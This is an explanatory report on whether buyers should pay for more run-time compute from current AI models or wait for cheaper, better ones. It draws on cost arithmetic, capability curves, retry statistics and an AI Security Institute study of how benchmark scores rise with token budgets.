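# Paying for AI performance at run time or waiting for a better model

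## What does a buyer get by spending more when a model runs?

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, proofs and instructions to other software. Training compute is the computing a developer spends once to produce the model. Run-time compute, also called inference compute or test-time compute, is the computing the finished model uses on each task. For years few buyers had reason to think about run-time compute. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) put the cost of a question to the company's chatbot ChatGPT at less than a penny before reasoning was introduced. Today a buyer can choose, within wide limits, how much computing a model spends on a task, and a larger amount often gives a better result. Buyers therefore have to decide whether to pay more for the model at hand or wait for a better one.

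Run-time compute is usually measured in tokens, units of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. Models read and write in tokens, and sellers bill by them. A budget is the most tokens, money or time that a model may use on one task. Token budgets are comparable only if they count the same things. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts all the tokens the tested model took in, wrote out and used for reasoning. Agents are models that work through many steps with tools. The institute estimates that they use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually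 do*.

Budgets of that size became useful with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced one called o1. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to successful attempts, and reported that its accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more computing at run time. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. According to Brown, o1 ran for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes, while current systems built around such models run for days or weeks.

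### Who pays for which computing

Training cost per task falls as a model is used for more tasks, but the run-time cost of each task does not. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer spends $100 million on training. That comes to ten cents per task over a billion tasks, or one cent over ten billion. If each task also takes $5 of run-time compute, that $5 stays the same however many tasks there are. In general, the cost per task is T/n + r, where T is the cost of training, n is the number of tasks and r is the run-time cost of one task.

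Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, compares the older arrangement to the software business, which has large upfront costs and small costs per extra customer. Heavy use of run-time compute moves the industry away from that cost structure. It also lets buyers choose how much to spend on each task. Training a model with ten times more compute raises the cost of everything the model does, whereas a user can spend a thousand times more on a hard mathematics problem and nothing extra on an easy question. Users with more money therefore get more capability, and Ord noted that OpenAI already charged ten times more for access to the versions of its models that used the most run-time compute.

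A buyer has plenty of room to spend more on a single task. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a rule of thumb that the compute for one pass through a model, which yields about one token, is close to the square root of the compute for training it. By that rule, a model that took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train needs about 10¹² for a token, and a task of a million tokens uses a millionth of the training compute (own arithmetic). The rule is rough, and over a model's lifetime, run-time compute for all users together often exceeds training compute. A buyer can therefore afford to spend a hundred times as much on a few important tasks, but not on every task. Redwood Research describes the same limit in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, noting that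 at some point the cost per task is too high for the AI to be useful.

Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a test in which the trade publication VentureBeat planted bugs in a real program and gave each model 15 attempts at repairs. With a limit of 70 tool calls per attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in nine, for about $29. With a limit of 100, it succeeded in ten, for about $33. The more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 also succeeded in ten under the lower limit, for about $89. The test shows that buyers already face a small-scale choice between paying for a larger budget and paying for a better model, but it does not rank the models, because a difference of one success in 15 could easily be chance.

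### The argument for buying early

The case for paying more now has three steps.

1. A model's score on a set of tasks rises with its budget.
2. Later models reach the same score on smaller budgets.
3. A level of performance that will be ordinary later is therefore available early, to those who pay for it.

The last step follows from the other two only if today's model can reach the level in question at some budget, and for some tasks no budget is enough.

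McFadyen and colleagues support the opening step on several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), though the results differ greatly between them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) supports the claim about later models with two results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 the model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by less than the token count, roughly threefold in eight months. The same article illustrates the conclusion with an imagined job, making an exact copy of a complex economic model's web interface. If the first AI able to do it charges $50,000, and costs fall tenfold a year, the price is $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A buyer who needs the copy this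 year therefore pays $45,000 more to have it a year earlier (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts that scarce computing will raise the price of the most capable systems for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller models that will soon match today's best.

Villalobos and Atkinson made an early version of the argument in July 2023, more than a year before o1. They estimated that extra run-time compute could, on some tasks, match a model trained with about 100 times more compute, but each use would take a hundred to a thousand times more computing. A hundredfold increase in training compute was then roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They concluded that spending more on running GPT-4 should make it possible to imitate a model larger than any in existence. They also expected companies to keep such amplified models away from the mass market,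 where cost per use matters most. They thought safety researchers could use the models early on to study capabilities before they became common, and AI companies could use them to speed up their own research.

The claim predates reasoning models, so its evidence came from search in the board game Hex, repeated attempts at programming problems and similar techniques. The unit it uses is also out of date. OpenAI has since published figures on how well its models predict text after pre-training, the long first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi finds little difference between the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, and credits most of the progress in between to later training stages and to reasoning. Although Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement,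 "one GPT generation" is no longer a dependable name for a hundredfold increase in training compute.

The expectation about AI companies has held up better. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures are totals across many tasks at list prices, which OpenAI does not pay, so we can't infer the budget for any one task from them.

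### How to read a logarithmic axis

A capability curve plots a model's score against its budget. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* argues that developers should publish these curves instead of single scores, and McFadyen and colleagues agree. Nearly all of these curves have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. Each tenfold step is called an order of magnitude.

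OpenAI's announcement of o1 contained two charts of this kind. One plots accuracy on the AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against run-time compute. In both, the dots rise in nearly a straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Epoch AI reports that Ord estimated each spans about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range of run-time compute, o1's accuracy rises from around 20% to around 80%.

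A straight line on such an axis has the form

score = a + b × log₁₀(budget),

where b, the slope, is the number of points that a tenfold budget adds. Here b is about 30. If we pretend that the cheapest dot cost $1 per problem, the line gives these values (own arithmetic, with invented prices):

| Budget per problem | Score | Extra spending for the last 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | – |
| $10 | 50% | $9 |
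| $100 | 80% | $90 |

Doubling the budget adds about nine points anywhere on the line, whether that means spending one more dollar or fifty more. Each further gain of about nine points therefore costs twice as much as the one before.

Ord's analysis in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) centres on the logarithmic horizontal axis. Readers are used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as those of Moore's law, where a straight line means exponential growth. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means diminishing returns to spending. Ord called exponentially rising cost characteristic of brute force and compared o1 with an actual brute-force experiment. *Large Language Monkeys* ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer, and its curves also look straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that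 o1 does better than brute force but could not confirm this from the chart alone.

Ord's second example was o3, which scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, when OpenAI presented it in December 2024. The best o1 result on the same chart was 32%. The high-budget version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much computing as the low-budget o1, and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI had also tuned o3 to the benchmark, and the chart showed no budget at which both models had run, which ruled out a like-for-like comparison. Assuming that computing costs fall about fourfold a year, Ord estimated that the thousandfold gap would take five years to close, and called the result a glimpse of what the same money should buy in 2030. Later measurements of falling prices make that date look too late, but his reasoning is still the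 simplest argument for buying early.

Ord found the shrinking returns disappointing. They are less disappointing for a buyer who can wait, because the price of a given level of performance also falls by a constant factor each year. Since performance rises in a straight line against spending on a logarithmic axis, the same budget buys an equal gain in performance each year.

### Slope, plateau and the rate of price fall

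How much a buyer gains by paying early depends on three measurements.

The slope determines how much the next few points cost, and it varies even within one model, as OpenAI's other figures for o1 show. With one attempt per problem, o1 scored 74% on the AIME. It scored 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring system ranked 1,000 attempts. That is about six points for each tenfold increase (own arithmetic), compared with 30 on the chart. The gain is smaller partly because o1 was already near the top of the scale, and partly because repeated attempts are a different way of spending the money.

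The plateau is the part of the curve where a larger budget adds almost nothing. If it lies below the level a buyer needs, the buyer can only wait for a better model. James Tillman argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that early reasoning models such as o1 stopped improving at about the length of the longest chains of thought they had produced in training, while some recent models keep improving well past that length, perhaps only in certain fields. Outsiders can rarely check this, because developers do not publish how much computing each training task used. A flat curve can also result from the test setup. McFadyen and colleagues point out that time limits, caps on the number of steps and poor handling of long texts can all produce one.

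The rate of price fall is the factor by which the lowest price of a fixed level of performance drops in a year. It determines how soon everyone can buy the early buyer's advantage cheaply, and estimates of it vary widely. According to Brown's lecture, capabilities costing "$1M today might cost $100 next year", a 10,000-fold drop. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, measured a drop of about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. At that rate, the million-dollar capability would still cost about $77,000 after one year and take more than three and a half years to reach $100 (own arithmetic).

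## How does extra computing at run time produce better answers?

In serial use, extra computing lets the model work longer on a single attempt, with each step building on the ones before it. In parallel use, the model makes many separate attempts at the same task, and the buyer keeps one result. Many systems combine the two, as board-game programs do when they search branching lines of play.

### One long attempt

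A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token it writes, and some problems need more than that. A chain of thought spreads the work over many tokens, because everything the model has written becomes part of the input for the next token.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the effect on a task designed to require no outside knowledge or planning, only looking up numbers and adding them. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named some of the words and asked for the running total. DeepSeek-V3, a leading model of the time, failed at even four steps when it had to answer immediately. Its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100 steps, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

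Tools provide feedback that reasoning alone can't supply. An agent repairing a program can run it, read the error message, change the code and run it again. When the agent notices a mistake this way, it can use some more tokens to fix it instead of failing the whole attempt.

Long attempts also run into the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. When the window fills up, the software around the model typically replaces the older text with a summary so the work can continue. Any detail missing from the summary is lost unless the agent saved it in a file.

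Accuracy can fall well before the context window is full. Sinha and colleagues altered the record of a model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong, then measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. Models that answered without reasoning first did worse than on their first turn even when the record had no errors, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors grew. Larger models had the same weakness. Reasoning models largely did not, so run-time compute spent on each step also helps keep later steps accurate.

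The other drawback of serial work is that it takes longer. At 100 tokens a second (an invented speed), a model needs almost four months to write a billion tokens, while a hundred copies working in parallel need 28 hours (own arithmetic). Noam Brown says in his lecture that parallel attempts shorten the wait but use computing less efficiently.

### Many attempts at the same task

Models pick each token partly at random, so the same request produces a different attempt each time. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

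chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. With a hundred attempts, it rises to 87%. If the chance on each attempt is zero, it stays at zero however many attempts the model makes.

A buyer who has seen only failures can't easily tell these two tasks apart. At p = 2%, ten attempts all fail 82% of the time. As a rule of thumb, k failures in a row are compatible with any p up to about 3/k at the usual 95% confidence level. The success rate could therefore be as high as about 3% after 100 failures, or about 0.03% after 10,000 (own arithmetic).

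The main early study of the method is *Large Language Monkeys* by Bradley Brown (not the OpenAI researcher), Juravsky and colleagues (2024). Ord compared its brute-force experiment with o1. Brown and colleagues point out that a model which gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem if it kept trying. In practice, then, p = 0 means that the chance of a correct answer is too small for any affordable number of attempts. On competitive programming, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight models of the Pythia family solved none, and the researchers suspect that these models had seen less code in training.

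### Why average curves rise slowly

On a single task, repeated attempts work fast once they start to work. Whatever the value of p, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts. Benchmark curves, by contrast, often climb steadily while the number of attempts grows a thousandfold or more. The difference comes from averaging over tasks of very different difficulty. Take an invented benchmark in which a fifth of the tasks have each of the following success rates per attempt (own arithmetic):

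| Attempts | p = 50% | p = 5% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.05% | p = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0% | 11% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 0% | 29% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 0% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 0% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 80% |

The average rises by just under 20 points with each tenfold increase in attempts, up to 1,000, which is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis. No single group of tasks improves this steadily, and a different group accounts for most of the gain at each stage. The average then levels off at 80% because the only tasks left unsolved are those with p = 0.

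Brown and colleagues found curves like this on most of the mathematics and programming tasks they tried, but did not explain them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) did so in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Using the same data on 128 mathematics problems, they confirmed that each problem follows the formula above, with failures vanishing exponentially. The average over all problems improves more slowly. Once most problems are solved, the share still unsolved shrinks roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, where b is a constant. They proved that this slower pattern arises when success rates bunch up near zero with a density proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, and, under mild conditions, only then. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the number of unsolved problems (own arithmetic).

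Training can change b. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analysed a simplified linear model in which a perfect checker recognises every success. More training data raised b, so extra attempts removed failures faster, up to a limit set by how many cases were inherently unpredictable. If large language models behave similarly, a later model would start from a higher score and gain more from each extra attempt. Levi's evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from simulations, data on how people label images, and a small experiment in which one model learned mathematics from another.

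Because tasks vary in difficulty, average success rates are also a poor guide to how much retries will help. METR, a research non-profit, times skilled people on software tasks and runs each AI several times on the same tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in 83% of these sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. If success depended only on the AI and the length of the task, and runs were otherwise independent, the figure would be about 60%.

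Suppose an agent succeeds in half of all runs. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task, a second attempt raises the share of tasks solved to 75%. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, a second attempt solves no additional tasks. METR's data fall between these extremes, closer to the second case than a simple average suggests.

### Recognising the right answer

A correct attempt among a thousand is useful only if the buyer can find it. Brown and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, and "precision" for the ability to pick that attempt out. Buyers have three common ways of picking.

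**Voting** picks the most frequent answer from many attempts. Choosing the winner takes little computing, but the method works only where answers can match exactly, which rules out essays but not numbers. According to Noam Brown's slides, voting raised the score of Minerva, an early mathematics model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems, and the gains stopped before 100 attempts. Gains have to stop because more votes only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often. If the correct answer turns up in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 35%, a large enough vote almost always picks the wrong one.

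**Scoring** uses a second model to rate each attempt and selects the one with the highest score. In principle this can rescue a rare correct answer, but Brown and colleagues got little from it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, they tested selection methods that used votes, scores or both, and the one that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. The scoring model was weak by today's standards, so the size of the gap is dated.

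Extra attempts can make results worse when the scorer is imperfect, because each one is another chance to produce a wrong answer that happens to score very well. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, derived this in a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. Error keeps falling as attempts increase if the scorer is close to the truth, but if it is far off, the chosen answer can get worse beyond an optimal number of attempts. They also observed such an optimum with small language models answering school mathematics questions. One remedy they discuss is to score only the answers that come up often, although this discards any correct answer that is rare.

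**Testing.** For some work, a program can check each attempt. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, and unit tests run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. In these cases, higher coverage directly improves performance. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, Brown and colleagues raised the share solved by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time scored 43% with one attempt. Five attempts with this cheaper model solved more problems than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same software setup, for $10.80 instead of $51. These results depend on having tests before the work begins, and a buyer with a new problem has to arrange them.

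Tests are also sometimes wrong. In the same study, 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different verdicts on the same code. In a set of programming contests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. For a buyer who makes many attempts, accepting wrong work is worse than rejecting correct work. Suppose a test passes every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. If 2% of attempts are correct (p = 2%), about two-thirds of those that pass are correct, but if p = 0.1%, only 9% are (own arithmetic). Making more attempts does not improve either share, so the hardest tasks, which need the most attempts, also need the strictest tests.

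For open-ended advice, there is usually no such test. Reading a thousand business plans at ten minutes each takes 167 hours (own arithmetic), and the reader may still not know which is best until years later. In such fields, the time needed to check answers limits how many are worth generating in parallel long before the price of tokens does.

### Long tasks and the half-life model

Length is one reason why p can be tiny. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. METR had estimated each agent's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Ord's model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work the task contains. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's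 half-life, h. The chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, because a long task consists of many smaller ones and failing any of them fails the whole. The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. An agent's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its half-life, or 50% time horizon. Its 99% time horizon should be about a seventieth of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, METR estimated time horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise.

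A task four half-lives long succeeds one time in 16. Since a chance of one in n takes n attempts on average, the number of retries doubles with every half-life added. Each attempt also takes longer. Suppose an attempt costs $10 per half-life of work, and a free and reliable test at the end shows whether it succeeded (own arithmetic, with invented prices):

| Length of task | Chance of success | Average attempts needed | Average cost of one success |
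|---|---|---|---|
| 1 half-life | 1 in 2 | 2 | $20 |
| 2 half-lives | 1 in 4 | 4 | $80 |
| 4 half-lives | 1 in 16 | 16 | $640 |
| 8 half-lives | 1 in 256 | 256 | $20,480 |

Cheaper computing offsets little of this growth. If prices fall tenfold, the same money covers tasks only about three half-lives longer. A new model with twice the half-life helps more with the longest task in the table, cutting the average number of attempts from 256 to 16.

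Testing the work in stages helps even more. If the buyer can divide the longest task into eight stages and test each before starting the next, each stage takes two attempts on average, and the task costs $160 instead of $20,480. The number of retries then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially. Many kinds of work can't be divided so neatly, and a half-finished design or argument is often harder to judge than a finished one.

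### When the failure rate changes

Sinha and colleagues apply the same mathematics to steps instead of minutes, and they state that it assumes accuracy stays constant from step to step and the model never corrects an error. Under those assumptions, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693 (this report's calculation). In their experiments, however, accuracy did not stay constant, because models that did not reason first made more errors when the record already contained errors.

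The other assumption, that a wrong step ends the attempt, fails when agents find and fix their mistakes. Their success then falls more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. People seem to work this way. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would complete about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, though he noted that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

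In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about AI agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data in which every model's failure rate fell during the task. The new curve replaces t/h in the exponent with (t/h)ᵏ, where k now stands for the shape of the curve and is about 0.6 for AI agents. On a task four half-lives long, success is then about 20% instead of 6%, so the task would seem to need five attempts instead of 16. On a task a quarter of a half-life long, success is 74% instead of 84% (own arithmetic).

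*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) has since challenged that conclusion by proving that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task, because of the averaging described above. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hard ones fail early, and the average curve flattens exactly as it would if agents became less likely to fail as they worked. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

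Zhao gets around this problem by using repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within each task and the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length, whatever that mix is, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. Two short runs do worse than one long run if the failure rate falls during a task, and better if it rises. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated the times. These findings rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and an apparent rise could mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time.

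The dispute matters for anyone planning to pay for retries. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of runs on tasks of a certain length. If every task has that success rate, a success takes five attempts on average. If half of the tasks have a rate of 39% and the other half 1%, the overall rate is still 20%, but a success takes about 51 attempts on average across the tasks (own arithmetic), and nearly all of the attempts go to the harder half.

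## How far do scores rise when the budget rises?

A larger budget raises scores a good deal on some kinds of task and hardly at all on others. To find out where it helps, McFadyen and colleagues ran 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven benchmarks. They allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens for each attempt.

### The institute's experiment

Six models took part in the main experiment: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. They worked on five benchmarks:

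- FrontierMath, from which the institute took 12 of the very hard mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields
- TerminalBench, a set of jobs that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects
- HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which a second model grades the answers against doctors' checklists.

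The institute added results it already had for two cybersecurity tests. The first has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Ten models took the first test and five took the second.

In the main experiment, each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, the software reported whether each answer was right, and the attempt ended with the first correct one. In the other, the model received only an acknowledgment of each answer. The software also stopped an attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. Whenever the context grew beyond 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced older text.

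An attempt counted as a success if any answer in it was correct, regardless of what the model submitted afterwards. The scores therefore measure coverage and apply to a buyer who can recognise the right answer among several.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

The institute compared scores at its own limits with scores at the budgets other testers usually allow. Those usual budgets had to be partly reconstructed, because 42 of 61 published sources gave no token limit and some testers limit working time or the number of steps instead. Where the usual budgets form a range, the comparison starts from the top of it. The last column, which is this report's own calculation, divides each gain in score by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

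| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

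On the two benchmarks with large gains, the spread is nearly as large as the gain, which suggests that some models benefited far more than others. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain amounts to between one and two problems (own arithmetic). The problems are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

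TerminalBench's gain looks small only because its budget grew by little more than a third. Its score rose almost as steeply per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's, although a slope measured over such a small increase is uncertain. HealthBench is the clearest case where a larger budget barely helped, since using more than 600 times as many tokens raised its score by a third of a point.

A later AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, reports larger gains. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, although the budget for Humanity's Last Exam went up to only 5 million tokens.

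For software, much of the difference comes from where each comparison starts. The post starts at one million tokens, near the bottom of the usual range on both benchmarks, so it includes the steep early part of each curve. The study's comparison starts later, after most of the gains.

That explanation fails for Humanity's Last Exam, where the post starts from a higher budget than the study does. A 22-point rise from 1 million tokens would be almost twice the study's entire rise from 64,000 tokens. The post's percentages are therefore probably relative to the starting score, not percentage points. FrontierMath fits this reading. Its average score rose by 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, to 62.5%. The starting score was therefore about 51%, and 11.7 is 23% of that (own arithmetic).

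### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues look for a plateau in the last doubling of the budget. They call a curve nearly flat if it rises there by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. This threshold is low, since a curve that gains only a third of a point from the doubling still counts as rising (own arithmetic).

By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. AISI also reports that models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of its cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was not, probably because it lacked the necessary ability. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, was not either, but it already completed most of the steps.

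On FrontierMath, the scores of the older models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early, while those of their successors mostly kept rising. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model's score was still rising at 64,000 tokens, but without feedback five of the six had leveled off by 5 million. SWE-Bench Pro shows no clear pattern. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

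Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench stopped before using the whole budget because the model kept submitting the same answer, even though the software prompted it after each answer to try a different approach. A larger budget would not have changed those attempts. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts without feedback used the whole budget, which fits its steeper curve.

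The institute can't say why HealthBench scores stay so flat as the budget rises. The models may lack the medical knowledge, the grading may not detect further improvements, or the software may be poorly suited to the task. The study used one simple set-up for every test, and the institute treats the results as a lower bound on what extra computing can achieve.

### Retrying with and without feedback

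Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with this feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, the effect of feedback on eventual success was too small to distinguish from chance.

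The larger gain is rarely achievable outside software and other work that a program can check. A person who can tell a model that its answer to an exam question is wrong usually knows the right answer already, so 9.3 points is the more realistic gain for such questions.

The number of useful retries also varies. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, models made 90% of their gain within three answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, they needed 12 or 13 answers, most of them short. On TerminalBench, they needed 14 answers without feedback but five with it, probably because feedback helped them decide when to try a different approach.

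### One long attempt or ten short ones

The institute also compared a single attempt using the whole budget with ten independent attempts using a tenth of it each. A task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
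| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Splitting the budget across several attempts helps only when each attempt gets enough tokens to reach an answer. A short exam answer takes few tokens, so ten attempts soon do better than one as the budget rises. A software repair may take millions of tokens before the model has anything worth submitting, and ten attempts that all stop before that point will all fail.

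On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into several short attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. So a buyer who uses a recent model on long technical work should probably try one long attempt before paying for several short ones.

Part of the 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably noise, because the model that graded the answers made large errors. Among answers on which two stronger models roughly agreed, it graded 17% too high by more than 0.2 and 18% too low by more than 0.2, on a scale where full marks are 1. Such errors cancel out in an average, but they don't cancel out in this comparison, as McFadyen and colleagues argue they do. The institute counted any grade above the median as a success, so one generous grade among ten attempts was enough to count the task as solved.

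### When longer work lowers the score

The institute's curves can never fall, because an attempt still counts as a success even if the model later replaces the right answer with a wrong one. A buyer who takes the last answer may end up with the wrong one. When the institute counted only the first or the last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall, because models that had found a correct solution kept it. In a small trial, using a separate model to choose the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

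Reasoning for longer before a single answer can also lower accuracy. The institute limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per step, the point at which *Humanity's Last Exam* had reported that accuracy peaks. Yet scores on the exam kept rising as the total budget grew into the millions of tokens. The two findings are compatible because the larger budget went mainly into further answers, each with the same reasoning limit. McFadyen and colleagues also cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a 2025 paper by Gema and colleagues, as evidence that longer attempts can hurt performance.

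A buyer with a good test can stop at the first answer that passes. Without such a test, a modest budget may give a better and cheaper result than a large one.

### What newer models do better

McFadyen and colleagues divide the progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves at least twice, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed. Efficiency depends on how many output tokens a successful attempt needs.

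The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on tasks of average difficulty. The two models are ten months apart on the main benchmarks and a year apart on the capture-the-flag tasks. The changes are this report's own calculations from the study's statistical coefficients, and an asterisk marks those too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
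|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | −32%* |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | +7%* |
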